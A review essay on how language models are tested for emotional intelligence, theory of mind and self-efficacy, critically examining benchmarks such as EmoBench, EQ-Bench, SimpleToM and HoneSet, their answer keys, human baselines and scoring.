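EmoBench tests, in English and Chinese, how well respondents understand emotions and apply that understanding. In one scenario that tests understanding, a teacher gives F as the highest mark because he thinks it stands for "Full", and a student receives an F on a hard test. The respondent has to choose what the student feels (pride) and why, and gets credit only if both answers are right. Models often answered "disappointment", which is how students in such stories usually react to an F.

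In one application question, Peter's best friend jokes that Peter is the reason their group keeps losing at video games. Models tended to choose an apology and a promise to improve. Sabour and colleagues prefer gentle humour because the friend is teasing Peter, not seriously criticising him.

Four annotators set the answer key for the application questions. Each divided one point among the options in steps of 0.25, and the option with the highest average became the correct answer. Their agreement was very high (kappa = 0.852), partly because two of the four had written or revised the question and the team changed questions in which two options seemed equally good. The agreement is therefore not good evidence that outsiders would choose the same answers.

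The human baseline also comes from a selected group. Of 70 people who registered, 48 took part, and each had to answer six screening questions from EmoBench correctly to qualify. Their average age was in the early twenties, and only 12 people answered each combination of task and language. The average human score therefore reflects people who had already done well on the same kind of question, which makes it harder for the models to match.

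In 2024, GPT-4 scored 59.8 percent on understanding and 75.5 percent on application in English. It clearly outperformed the other models but fell short of the human average on both tasks, though these scores are now out of date. Sabour and colleagues concluded that models find understanding much harder than application, but they note that this is partly because understanding questions require two right answers. That requirement may explain most of the gap for GPT-4. If its two answers were independent and equally accurate, each would be right about 77 percent of the time (0.77 × 0.77 is about 0.59), which is close to its application score. Guessing gives only 2.6 percent on understanding, compared with 24.1 percent on application.

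### Five standard tests

Schlegel and colleagues found the opposite with established tests and somewhat newer models. In December 2024 and January 2025 they gave five tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, ten times each. The models averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for the people in the original validation studies.

Besides the STEM and the STEU, they used the GEMOK-Blends, which asks which two emotions a character felt, and two workplace subtests of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo). The raw scores are hard to compare because the tests differ in how easy they are to guess. A standard correction puts guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 100 percent:

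corrected score = (score − guessing score) / (1 − guessing score)

| Test | Guessing | People | Models | People, corrected | Models, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 25% | 52% | 78% | 36% | 71% |
| STEU | 20% | 60% | 78% | 50% | 73% |
| GEMOK-Blends | 20% | 67% | 85% | 59% | 81% |
| GECo Regulation | 50% | 56% | 86% | 12% | 72% |
| GECo Management | 20% | 45% | 75% | 31% | 69% |

Random guessing scores 50 percent on the Regulation subtest, because respondents pick two of four thoughts, two of which are helpful, and get half a point for each helpful one. People score barely higher than that, probably because the instructions ask what they *would* think in the situation, not what would be best to think. The Management subtest similarly asks what they would most likely do. Someone who admits to brooding over criticism from a boss loses points, whereas a model can pick the healthiest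 thought. Both subtests are therefore partly self-reports scored against an answer key, and they have the largest raw gaps between models and people, at 30 points each.

The people in the validation studies were mostly students. Schlegel and colleagues later gave the original tests, with short versions of the STEM and STEU, to 467 adults in Britain and the United States, who averaged 62 percent. The models still have a clear lead over these adults, but it is about 19 points rather than 25. The short versions of the STEM and STEU contain only some of the items, so this comparison is inexact.

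Those adults also took new versions of the tests that ChatGPT-4 had written. The researchers first told the model the right answers to any original items it had missed, then had it write new scenarios, options and answer keys. Another 434 people compared the old and new scenarios and judged 88 percent of the new ones to be not very similar to any original.

People averaged 62 percent on the original tests and 63 percent on the new versions, and Schlegel and colleagues report that the two sets were statistically equivalent in difficulty. But scores on individual tests differed widely, in both directions. People scored 93 percent on the new STEM and 69 percent on the original, but 47 percent on the new GEMOK-Blends and 68 percent on the original. Because ChatGPT-4 wrote both the questions and the answer key, a low score could mean that the questions are hard or that the key is wrong. Cronbach's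 alpha for the new versions ranged from 0.11 to 0.94. Schlegel and colleagues recommend the model for drafting items but say that it can't replace pilot and validation studies, which seems right.

### How EQ-Bench changed

Models answer EQ-Bench with numbers instead of choosing an option. In the first version, from December 2023, a model read a dialogue and rated how strongly a character would feel each of four emotions. There were 60 questions, and the score depended on how far the model's ratings were from reference ratings that Paech, the test's author, had set. Paech rescaled each set of ratings to add up to 10, because respondents might reasonably differ on what counts as a 10.

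Suppose the reference ratings are 8 for anger, 2 for surprise and 0 for the other two emotions. A model that answers 4, 1, 0 and 0 gets a perfect score after rescaling, although its anger rating is only half the reference rating. Version 2 compares the ratings directly, so this model loses points. To allow for honest disagreement, it discounts differences of 1 to 4 and counts larger ones in full.

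The second version also has 171 questions. According to the project's notes on EQ-Bench, small changes in settings, such as the prompt format, could shift a rating on a 0-to-10 scale more easily than they could change an "A" to a "B", and the extra questions made scores more stable. Another reason for the new scoring was that a few models, such as Mixtral 8x7B, had scored unusually low compared with their results on other benchmarks. The change may have been sensible, but it means agreement with those benchmarks is no longer independent evidence that version 2 works.

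Scores on the first version of EQ-Bench correlated at 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Paech suggests that both may capture similar aspects of broad intelligence. If so, EQ-Bench had little discriminant validity, because a model's exam results predicted its emotional intelligence score almost perfectly. In people, the original tests that Schlegel and colleagues used correlated with vocabulary at only 0.24 on average. The difference is partly because language models vary enormously in overall capability, which raises the correlation between any two tests.

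EQ-Bench 3, from 2025, dropped the reference ratings. Models now play out situations such as a relationship conflict or a dispute at work, and they have to set out what they and the other people are thinking and feeling before they reply. An LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet by default, compares two models' transcripts on eight criteria, including empathy, depth of insight and whether the model offers validation or challenge where appropriate. These comparisons produce an Elo rating. The judge can also score each model individually, but according to the project's notes on EQ-Bench, this separates the best models much less well.

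This is closer to what an assistant does, but the scores now depend on a single model's judgment. The developer shortens transcripts before comparison so that longer answers don't win just by being long, and acknowledges that the judge may have other biases. LLM Stats' *EQ-Bench* describes 45 scenarios, most with pre-written prompts over three turns. In those scenarios, a clumsy reply can't upset the other person, because their next message is already fixed.

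### Results from 2026

*AttuneBench* sets its answer key in a fourth way, by asking the people whose emotions are being judged. Pareto, the company behind the benchmark, argues in *Introducing AttuneBench* that only the participant in a conversation knows what they felt and what response they wanted. Its website, *How Well Do LLMs*, describes 200 conversations with AI models on subjects such as career doubts and family tension. The 12 participants recorded their emotions during the conversations, and 11 models then had to infer what they had felt and which replies they preferred.

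Claude Opus 4.6 led the AttuneBench leaderboard with a composite score of 54.3, and the 2026 models scored between about 50 and 54. These scores are too close to separate the models well, especially since all the conversations come from 12 people. *AttuneBench* (2026) reports that rankings on the separate abilities, such as tracking emotions and generating responses, were largely independent. The abilities may be distinct, or the models may be so close that chance decides much of each ranking. Reliability figures for each ability are needed to distinguish these explanations.

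*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) supports the first explanation. It tested nine models, including GPT-5, and found that those good at perceiving emotions often failed to stay empathetic during an interaction.

Some older tests no longer distinguish between models either. In *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard both scored 97 on a written test of emotional awareness, on which French men average 56 and French women 59. The five tests that Schlegel and colleagues used are also of little use for ranking models, since all six models averaged between 76 and 84 percent and the same items were mostly hard for all of them.

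### Does a high score mean better support?

The models may have been trained on some of the questions, because the full item lists for the STEM, STEU and GEMOK-Blends are available online. Schlegel and colleagues did not check for contamination. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the whole result, because the models' corrected score on the GECo Regulation subtest, whose items are under copyright, was 72 percent, about the same as on the STEM and STEU. Copyrighted items can still leak into training data, so a better check would be to give models newly written scenarios with answer keys set by people.

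Agreement with popular opinion is harder to rule out. Across 105 items, models did better on those that more people answered correctly (correlation 0.46). Schlegel and colleagues suggest that people and models use the cues in the text in similar ways, but models that tend to give the popular answer would produce the same pattern. The informative items are those on which most people choose the same wrong option, because they show whether models also choose that option or identify the keyed answer.

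Written scenarios also state emotional cues that a person would have to notice in real life, such as a character's racing heart or a colleague starting to cry. Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that tests for people often include tone of voice and facial expressions. *EmoBench-M* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extends testing to multimodal models, with tasks that range from basic emotion recognition to socially complex situations. For an assistant that only exchanges text, the lack of faces matters less than the fact that users often leave out information that a test scenario would include.

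The most direct evidence would come from testing several models this way, having people talk to each one about real problems, and checking whether the higher-scoring models helped more. None of these studies did this. *AttuneBench* comes closest because it compares models' judgments with people's own reports, but it measures which reply a person preferred, which may be the one that flattered them, and not whether they were better off afterwards.

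In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues instead test how models behave in simulated conversations, which an LLM judge scored. Emotional support was a common strength of the ten models. Across all areas, however, they showed desirable behaviours in 68.7 percent of evaluations and avoided undesirable ones in only 53.1 percent. Human experts agreed with the judge in 83.3 percent of the cases they reviewed. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a benchmark that also moves towards realistic conversations and was developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts.

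Schlegel and colleagues make a good case that the scores matter even if models don't feel anything, because many uses do not require feeling. Someone who asks how to calm an angry client needs sound advice, and a model can give it without sharing the client's anger. They add that people often know the right response but fail to give it because they are tired or in a bad mood, whereas a model can apply its knowledge every time.

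The first part of this reply is convincing, and it makes knowledge tests relevant to an assistant that gives advice. The second part assumes that a model which picks the right option will also act on it in conversation. In a multiple-choice test, the emotional problem is already identified and the solution is listed among the options. A user who asks for help with a resignation letter may not mention being distressed, so the model has to notice the distress, come up with a suitable response and sustain it through the conversation.

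## Theory of mind tests

The events in a false-belief story determine what each character has seen and therefore believes, so the test doesn't need experts or a crowd to set its answer key. Researchers disagree about how models reach the right answers and whether models use those answers when a task calls for them.

### The false-belief task and its controls

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) gives a typical unexpected-transfer story. John and Mark are in a room with a cat, a box and a basket. John puts the cat in the basket and leaves for school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to the box and leaves for work. John comes home and wants to play with the cat.

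The model completes two sentences. "The cat jumps out of the" should end in "box", which tests whether the model has followed the story. "John will look for the cat in the" should end in "basket", because John did not see the move.

A model could also arrive at "basket" by always naming the place where John put the cat, or simply by assuming that he is mistaken. Kosinski therefore added three true-belief controls, which change the story as little as possible:

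| Version | What happens | Where John will look |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Mark moves the cat while John is away | Basket |
| Present | John watches Mark move the cat | Box |
| Informed | Mark phones John and tells him about the move | Box |
| No transfer | Mark plays with the cat and puts it back | Basket |

A model that always names the place where John put the cat gets two of the controls wrong, and one that always assumes he is mistaken gets all three wrong. Each version also has a mirror image that swaps the box and the basket. With two prompts per story, a task has 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 prompts, and a model gets credit only if it answers all 16 correctly.

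Higher-order questions concern beliefs about beliefs. Suppose John secretly watched through the window while Mark moved the cat. John knows the cat is in the box, but Mark thinks John still expects to find it in the basket. "Where does Mark think John will look?" is a second-order question, and each extra level adds another belief to keep track of. The imposing memory task, one of the datasets in Li and colleagues' benchmark, goes up to the fifth level. It also includes questions about plain facts in the same stories, so a tester can see whether a wrong answer comes from failing to follow the nested beliefs or the plot.

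### Strange stories and other non-literal language

In the strange stories test, also part of Li and colleagues' benchmark, test-takers judge whether what a character said was true and explain why the character said it. *Theory of Mind Deficit versus Faulty Procedural Memory in Autism Spectrum Disorders* describes a story in which Ann's mother brings her a favourite meal. Ann keeps watching television and doesn't thank her, and her mother says, "That's what I call politeness!" A good answer explains the remark in terms of what the mother thinks or feels.

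*A Study of Theory of Mind in Paranoid Schizophrenia* describes a double bluff in which a captured soldier tells the enemy where his army's vehicles really are because he expects them to think he is lying. Explaining his answer requires reasoning about a second-order belief, since the soldier relies on what he thinks his captors believe about his intentions.

In the hinting task, the respondent has to work out what a speaker wants from an indirect remark, such as that a room is a bit hot. The faux pas test uses stories in which someone offends another person without meaning to. For example, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The respondent has to recognise both that Jill would be hurt and that Lisa did not know the curtains were new.

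### Kosinski's results and Ullman's alterations

The first version of Kosinski's paper, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (early 2023), had no true-belief controls. In it, the best GPT-3 model, davinci-003, solved 90 percent of 40 false-belief tasks. Kosinski revised the stories after reviewers' comments, and the score fell to 60 percent. Adding the controls lowered it to 20 percent, a drop that remains the clearest demonstration of why they matter. GPT-4's score fell less, from 95 to 75 percent (90 percent on unexpected contents tasks and 60 percent on unexpected transfer tasks).

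Kosinski compares GPT-4's score with that of six-year-old children. The comparison is loose, because studies of children rarely require 16 correct answers per task. If the answers were independent, a model that got 98 percent of prompts right would solve about 75 percent of tasks, and one that got 90 percent right would solve about 20 percent. He also reports a correlation of 0.98 between the two kinds of task across 11 models, which he takes as a sign that one ability underlies both. But much of that correlation, like the one between EQ-Bench and MMLU, may only reflect how widely the models differ in overall capability, since they range from GPT-1 to GPT-4.

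Ullman (2023) replied to the first version with eight altered stories in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In the original contents story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the altered versions, the bag is transparent, Sam cannot read, a trusted friend has told her what is inside, or she filled and labelled the bag herself. The model, which Ullman calls GPT-3.5, still completed the sentence about Sam's belief with "chocolate". In the transfer story, it predicted that Mark, who had moved the cat to the box himself, would think the cat was in the basket. Across the eight alterations, the model gave the wrong belief a probability of 87 to 99 percent.

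Some errors depended on how the question was worded. When the sentence about the transparent bag was "She loves eating", the model favoured popcorn, the right answer, at 58 percent. An earlier version of the paper had reported the opposite, and Ullman traced the difference to an extra space in the prompt.

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine answers 100 small multiplication problems correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, it probably has not learned to multiply. Kosinski objects that Ullman altered only two of the 40 tasks, too few to show how often a model fails, and that a model may fail the transparent-bag task because it lacks the concept of transparency. The second objection is reasonable for the bag but doesn't explain the error about Mark, where nothing physical has changed. Another of the eight stories is flawed because Mark phones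 John to say that he is going to move the cat, and John believes him, yet the story still ends by stating that John doesn't know what happened while he was away.

Shapira and colleagues made a similar objection in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it. *ToMBench* (2024) cites their work and Ullman's as evidence that small changes sharply lower models' scores, and that models may be relying on accidental patterns. In standard transfer stories, for example, the right answer is usually the place where the absent character left the object. Changing the names and objects doesn't remove that shortcut, because the structure stays the same.

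### Comparing models with people

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covers 58 papers and finds that most used false-belief tests and that GPT models were tested most often. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave a wider set of tests to 250 people, about 50 per test. They ran each test 15 times on each model, in separate chats. They wrote new items for every test except irony, because the existing irony items were not publicly available.

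| Test | Items | GPT-4 against people | GPT-3.5 against people | Llama 2 70B against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 7 | Both near perfect | Both near perfect | Both near perfect |
| Irony | 12 | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hinting | 16 | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Strange stories | 12 | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Faux pas | 15 | Worse | Worse | Better |

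On the faux pas test, Llama 2, otherwise the weakest model, scored higher than the human participants and the other models. The researchers scored only the last question about each story, which asked whether the speaker knew the fact that made the remark hurtful, such as that the curtains she criticised were new. The correct answer was always no. The GPT models recognised that the remark would hurt, but usually replied that the story didn't give enough information about what the speaker knew. Only 2 of 349 responses said that the speaker did know.

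Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations: the models could not infer the speaker's ignorance, could not choose between possibilities, or made the inference but would not commit to it. To distinguish between these, the researchers asked the models whether the speaker more likely knew or did not know. GPT-4 then answered every item correctly, which supports the third explanation.

However, a model that always assumed ignorance would also get a perfect score on this version. The researchers therefore wrote stories with three endings. In one story, Michael, who was an awkward teenager and wrote poetry, meets a former classmate at a school reunion. She either makes fun of the awkward boy who wrote poems, asks where the bar is, or asks whether Michael still writes poetry. GPT-4 changed its answers appropriately with the ending. Llama 2 treated the last two endings much alike and reported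 an offensive remark in every story, so its high faux pas score came at least partly from a bias.

After the question about the bar, GPT-4 said it was unsure in 42 of 90 responses, while people said so in 28 of 303. The remark doesn't indicate whether she recognised Michael, so GPT-4's caution seems more justified than people's confidence. A test that marks "not enough information" as wrong partly measures willingness to guess.

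Strachan and colleagues also gave 757 people false-belief stories with alterations like Ullman's. The GPT models did poorly, as before, but people failed half of the alterations too. Ullman's assumption that these changes would not matter to anyone with a theory of mind is therefore too strong, and a model's failure on such a story means little until people have tried the same story.

### Stating a belief and using it

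People who know what someone believes normally use that knowledge to predict what the person will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models do the same, using 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to judge whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, predict whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, given that she paid, judge whether that was reasonable. Random guessing would score 50 percent on each question.

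| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

A judgment score of 10 percent is far below chance, so the model must be making the same mistake repeatedly. It condemns Mary for buying food that only the reader knows is mouldy. Reasoning step by step did not reliably prevent this kind of error. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger of a bite and concluded that the neighbour would alert animal control.

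Reminding a model of its own answer to the mental state question helped more. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 67.0 to 96.9 percent on behaviour and from 24.9 to 84.1 percent on judgment. The model could use this information when reminded of it, but often failed to do so unaided. With the reminder, GPT-4o reached 82.8 percent on behaviour but only 42.2 percent on judgment.

The size of the gap is less certain than it appears in the table, because SimpleToM has the same weakness as the faux pas test. The main character is always unaware, so "no" is always the right answer about awareness, and the action in the judgment question is always reasonable. A model that tended to answer "no" about awareness and to call any action involving mould or snakes unreasonable would show much the same gap. "Reasonable" is also ambiguous, since buying mouldy food turns out badly even if Mary is not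 to blame. Gu and colleagues report that people answer the questions more consistently, so the wording can't fully explain the gap, but matched stories in which Mary has seen the mould would make the result much stronger.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make a similar distinction with games. They call predicting another player's behaviour *literal* theory of mind and adapting to that behaviour *functional* theory of mind. In their simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The measure of adaptation is regret:

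regret per round = (points from the best possible play − points the model earned) / number of rounds

Perfect play earns 1 point per round and random play averages 0, so random play has a regret of 1. Riemer and colleagues also calculated the regret a model would have if it always played the move that beats the one it predicted. A wrong prediction leads to a tie or a loss, which score on average 1.5 points less than a win if they are equally likely. A model that predicts 96.7 percent of moves correctly should therefore have a regret of about 0.033 × 1.5 = 0.05.

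| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it followed its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 2 predicted the opponent almost perfectly but played no better than chance. Llama 3 70B did better, but its regret was still 0.24 when the prompt included the opponent's next move. The distilled DeepSeek model, a smaller model trained on the outputs of a reasoning model, predicted poorly but played almost perfectly. It played badly, with a regret of 0.91, against an opponent in the same game whose moves depended on the previous round.

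These results show that good prediction can occur without good action, and vice versa. They provide less evidence about the ability to infer beliefs, because the learning program predicted 97.4 percent of moves just by counting the opponent's previous moves. *EnactToM* (2026) comes closer to measuring the original construct. It tests agents that have to coordinate in a simulated environment. Several models scored substantially higher on direct questions about others' mental states than on completing the tasks.

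### What reasoning models changed

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering: GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini. All four solved every first-order Sally-Anne story, and Grok-3-mini made the only error on the second-order stories. The models made no mistakes on Strange Stories about lies, pretence, jokes, white lies or misunderstandings, and few on those about sarcasm and double bluffs. On higher-order questions, which went up to the fifth level, they made only a handful of errors, all at the third level.

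De Haan and colleagues also wrote new stories based on seven of Ullman's eight alterations, in case the originals were in the training data. Averaging their scores for the four reasoning models gives the last column:

| Alteration | Wrong belief, GPT-3.5 (2023) | Score, reasoning models (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent container, contents story | 95% | 94% |
| Character cannot read the label | 98% | 81% |
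| Trusted friend reveals the contents | 97% | 94% |
| Character filled and labelled the container | 87% | 88% |
| Transparent containers, transfer story | 94% | 13% |
| Object *on* a container, not in it | 97% | 0% |
| Character hears about the move | 97% | 100% |

Models now avoid most of the failures that Ullman found, although each score comes from only two questions per model. Results from Claude, whose reasoning the researchers could switch off, show that reasoning contributed to the improvement. On the five alterations that models can now mostly handle, Claude scored 100 percent with reasoning and 70 percent without.

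The two remaining failures both involve an object in plain view. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, Lin moves it to a suitcase, and Adu returns. In its reasoning, Claude described this as a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they would have to picture the scene to notice how it differs from the classic task. But they did not test people on the new stories, and some people might also say that Adu would look first where the flower used to be.

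The gap between stating a belief and using it has lasted longer. DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview did better on SimpleToM than the models without built-in reasoning, but GPT-5, the newest model tested, still scored 98.5 percent on mental state questions and only 40.0 percent on judgment questions. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, so the gap may be smaller now. De Haan and colleagues did not repeat the faux pas test, so their study does not show whether reasoning models still decline to commit themselves.

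### Mental-state reasoning or pattern matching

The case that language models reason about mental states is that they now answer correctly on new stories, true-belief controls and most altered versions of the tests. A model that only recalled the ending of a familiar story could not correctly answer four versions of it that have different answers. Performance also improves with scale. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that Trott and colleagues found, across 41 open models, that larger ones were more sensitive to what a character could know.

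However, models still get some stories wrong in just the way a memorised script would predict. Sclar and colleagues (2025), cited in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026), searched for stories that models find difficult by varying who enters, leaves, talks or moves things. On those stories, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9 percent and Llama 3.1 70B's to 0. The search selected for difficulty, so these figures do not represent typical accuracy, but they show that theory-of-mind ability was patchy in models without built-in reasoning. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* that Kosinski's controls exclude only simple shortcuts, and they ask for further controls for associative learning.

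Sahin and colleagues' own experiment suggests that the choice between the two explanations is too narrow. They examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, mainly in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. To measure how much a head affected the answer, they replaced its output on one story with its output on a matched story. One group of heads responded when a character's belief no longer matched reality, and a later group retrieved the answer.

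The first group had the same function when the outdated information was in a photograph taken before an object moved, or in a Python variable that kept a copy of an old list. In tests of activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activations to change its output, a direction derived from photograph stories changed the answers to belief questions slightly more than one derived from belief stories did. Transfer to the other tasks was weaker, so some processing may also be specific to beliefs.

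A memorised Sally-Anne story would not help with Python code, so this model was doing more than recalling stories. But its mechanism isn't specific to minds, whereas one region of the human brain responds substantially more to false beliefs than to false photographs. If theory of mind only means tracking a representation that differs from reality, the model has part of it. The term usually also covers knowing what people are likely to notice and how they act on their beliefs, and the SimpleToM results suggest that models are less dependable at this.

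Ullman argues that a model that passes every variation might still not have a theory of mind, because people judge minds by the process behind behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. This is a fair warning about the classic tests, but some results would still help distinguish the explanations. In the story of the flower in plain view, a tester could ask both whether Adu can see the flower from the door and where he will look. If a model answers that Adu can see the flower but will look in the old place, it has probably followed the familiar script instead of tracking his belief. If it answers that he can't see the flower, it has misinterpreted the scene, and its prediction may follow sensibly from that mistake. People would have to answer the same questions, and half the stories should have an informed character so that no fixed answer could succeed. If the model has a theory of mind,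 changing the internal signal that Sahin and colleagues found should alter all of its predictions, judgments of blame and moves in a game. If only its answer to "where will he look?" changed, that would suggest a narrow skill at false-belief questions.

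## Self-efficacy compared with actual performance

A tester can check a model's self-reported self-efficacy by setting the task and seeing whether the model succeeds, but some well-known comparisons never measure success.

Self-efficacy in Bandura's sense is a belief, so it may be higher or lower than a person's real ability. According to Simply Psychology's *Bandura’s Self-Efficacy Theory Of Motivation In Psychology*, Bandura considered experience the most powerful source of this belief. Success at a task strengthens it, and repeated failure tends to weaken it. The belief also affects behaviour, since people who doubt their abilities tend to avoid hard tasks or give up on them easily.

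### The General Self-Efficacy Scale

The standard self-efficacy questionnaire dates from 1979. Schwarzer and Jerusalem, in *The General Self-Efficacy Scale (GSE)*, say they created it to predict how people cope with daily hassles and stressful events. It has ten statements, such as "I can solve most problems if I invest the necessary effort." Respondents rate each from 1 ("not at all true") to 4 ("exactly true"), so totals run from 10 to 40. Old Dominion University's *General Self-Efficacy Scale (GSE)* (2022) gives Cronbach's alphas of 0.76 to 0.90 and reports that higher scorers tend to be more optimistic and less depressed. The international average is 29.55. PsyToolkit notes that the scale has no reverse-scored items, so it cannot detect acquiescence.

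Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, gave the scale to ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Each model took it with no task beforehand, and after three maths problems, three common-sense questions or three texts to summarise. Of the 400 item scores, 380 were identical across three runs, and alpha ranged from 0.79 to 0.92.

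A model's answers can be stable without measuring what the scale is meant to measure. At least eight of the ten models gave the lowest possible rating to a statement about getting their own way despite opposition. Models with low totals tended to produce explanations that words such as "effort" and "coping" do not apply to an AI. Qwen3-30B rated all ten statements 1 when given no task beforehand. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the scale captures a model's style of communication more than its competence, which seems right.

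The tasks could not have shown much of a link between self-efficacy and competence, because every model answered all the maths and common-sense questions correctly, while their self-efficacy totals ranged from 18 to 31. After the maths problems, Qwen3-30B's total rose from 10 to 30 and that of the smaller Qwen3-4B fell from 29 to 19, although both had solved every problem. Only the summaries varied in quality. Grok 4 had the highest average total and missed details in at least two of the three texts, but three texts are too few to rank ten models.

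### Six statements and 930 requests

The scale's FAQ, from Freie Universität Berlin, advises researchers who want to predict a particular behaviour to use a specific scale, and suggests writing items for it. Li and colleagues wrote such items for language models, redefining self-efficacy as stated confidence in handling a kind of request. Their six statements match the six categories of HoneSet, a dataset that Gao, Wu and colleagues (2024) built in *HonestLLM* from requests they believed language models could not properly fulfil. Gao and colleagues count 930 requests, so the figure of 987 in Li and colleagues' overview is probably a mistake.

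| Category | What the model rates | Example request in HoneSet |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty input | Spotting ambiguities and factual errors | Assess democracy in the Greek pantheon |
| Live information | Using real-time data or external tools | Show the most-watched films on Netflix now |
| Professional questions | Answering complex questions in fields such as medicine | Name the exact toxin that causes Haff disease |
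| Non-text data | Processing data other than text | Judge the emotions of the people in a photo |
| Sensory perception | Sensing or physically interacting with the world | Join a timed contest with building bricks |
| Identity | Recognising that it is an AI model | Recall your memories from three years ago |

The models rated each statement from 0 to 100, which Li and colleagues rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The models then answered the HoneSet requests, and GPT-4 and Llama3-70b judged whether each answer reflected the statement for its category. The researchers decided the cases on which the judges disagreed. This gives

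confidence rate = answers that match the statement / all answers in the category

Each cell below shows the model's rating of itself, followed by its confidence rate:

| Model | Faulty input | Live information | Professional | Non-text | Sensory | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.60 / 0.37 | 0.40 / 0.26 | 0.56 / 0.41 | 0.40 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.38 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 / 0.99 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.71 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.09 | 0.00 / 0.21 | 1.00 / 0.93 |
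| GLM4 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 0.61 / 0.16 | 0.80 / 0.17 | 0.91 / 0.21 | 0.00 / 0.40 | 1.00 / 0.90 |
| Llama3-70b | 0.75 / 0.96 | 0.30 / 0.66 | 0.50 / 0.17 | 0.30 / 0.54 | 0.00 / 0.64 | 1.00 / 0.85 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.50 / 0.67 | 0.70 / 0.53 | 0.00 / 0.65 | 0.60 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 0.44 |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 0.93 / 0.82 | 0.91 / 0.49 | 0.53 / 0.21 | 0.10 / 0.53 | 0.00 / 0.52 | 1.00 / 0.44 |
| Mixtral-8x22b | 0.83 / 0.94 | 0.35 / 0.15 | 0.75 / 0.03 | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.00 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.97 |

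Li and colleagues' main example of a mismatch between self-ratings and responses is Mixtral-8x7b. It rated itself 0.10 on non-text data, but its confidence rate, the share of requests it answered without admitting a limit, was 0.528. They say that GPT-4's ratings generally match its responses. The two are within about 0.2 of each other in five categories, but on professional questions GPT-4 rated itself 0.71 and had a confidence rate of 0.014.

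### What the confidence rate counts

The paper's main text describes the confidence rate as the likelihood of "successfully responding" without admitting limitations, but the appendix defines it as the share of answers that match the statement. Neither judge had to check whether an answer was right, so the rate does not measure success.

The two explanations also conflict. A model matches the faulty-input statement by pointing out the error in a request, and the identity statement by making clear that it is an AI. High rates in those categories therefore reflect candour about a problem, whereas high rates in the live information and non-text categories mean that the model answered as if it had data it lacked. The sensory column is even harder to interpret because its printed statement uses "cannot" where the other five use "can".

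GPT-4's large gap on professional questions could arise even if its self-rating is accurate. The statement it rated covers complex professional questions in general, but HoneSet contains only questions selected because models were expected to struggle with them. Under Gao and colleagues' principles, a model should add a disclaimer even to a calculation such as e¹⁰, which it might well get right. GPT-4 could therefore answer most medical questions competently, add a warning to the obscure ones and receive both scores. A rating of 71 also means "agree" on the questionnaire's scale, not that the model expects to succeed 71 percent of the time. All seven models rated themselves above their confidence rate in this category, which suggests that the mismatch comes at least partly from the measure.

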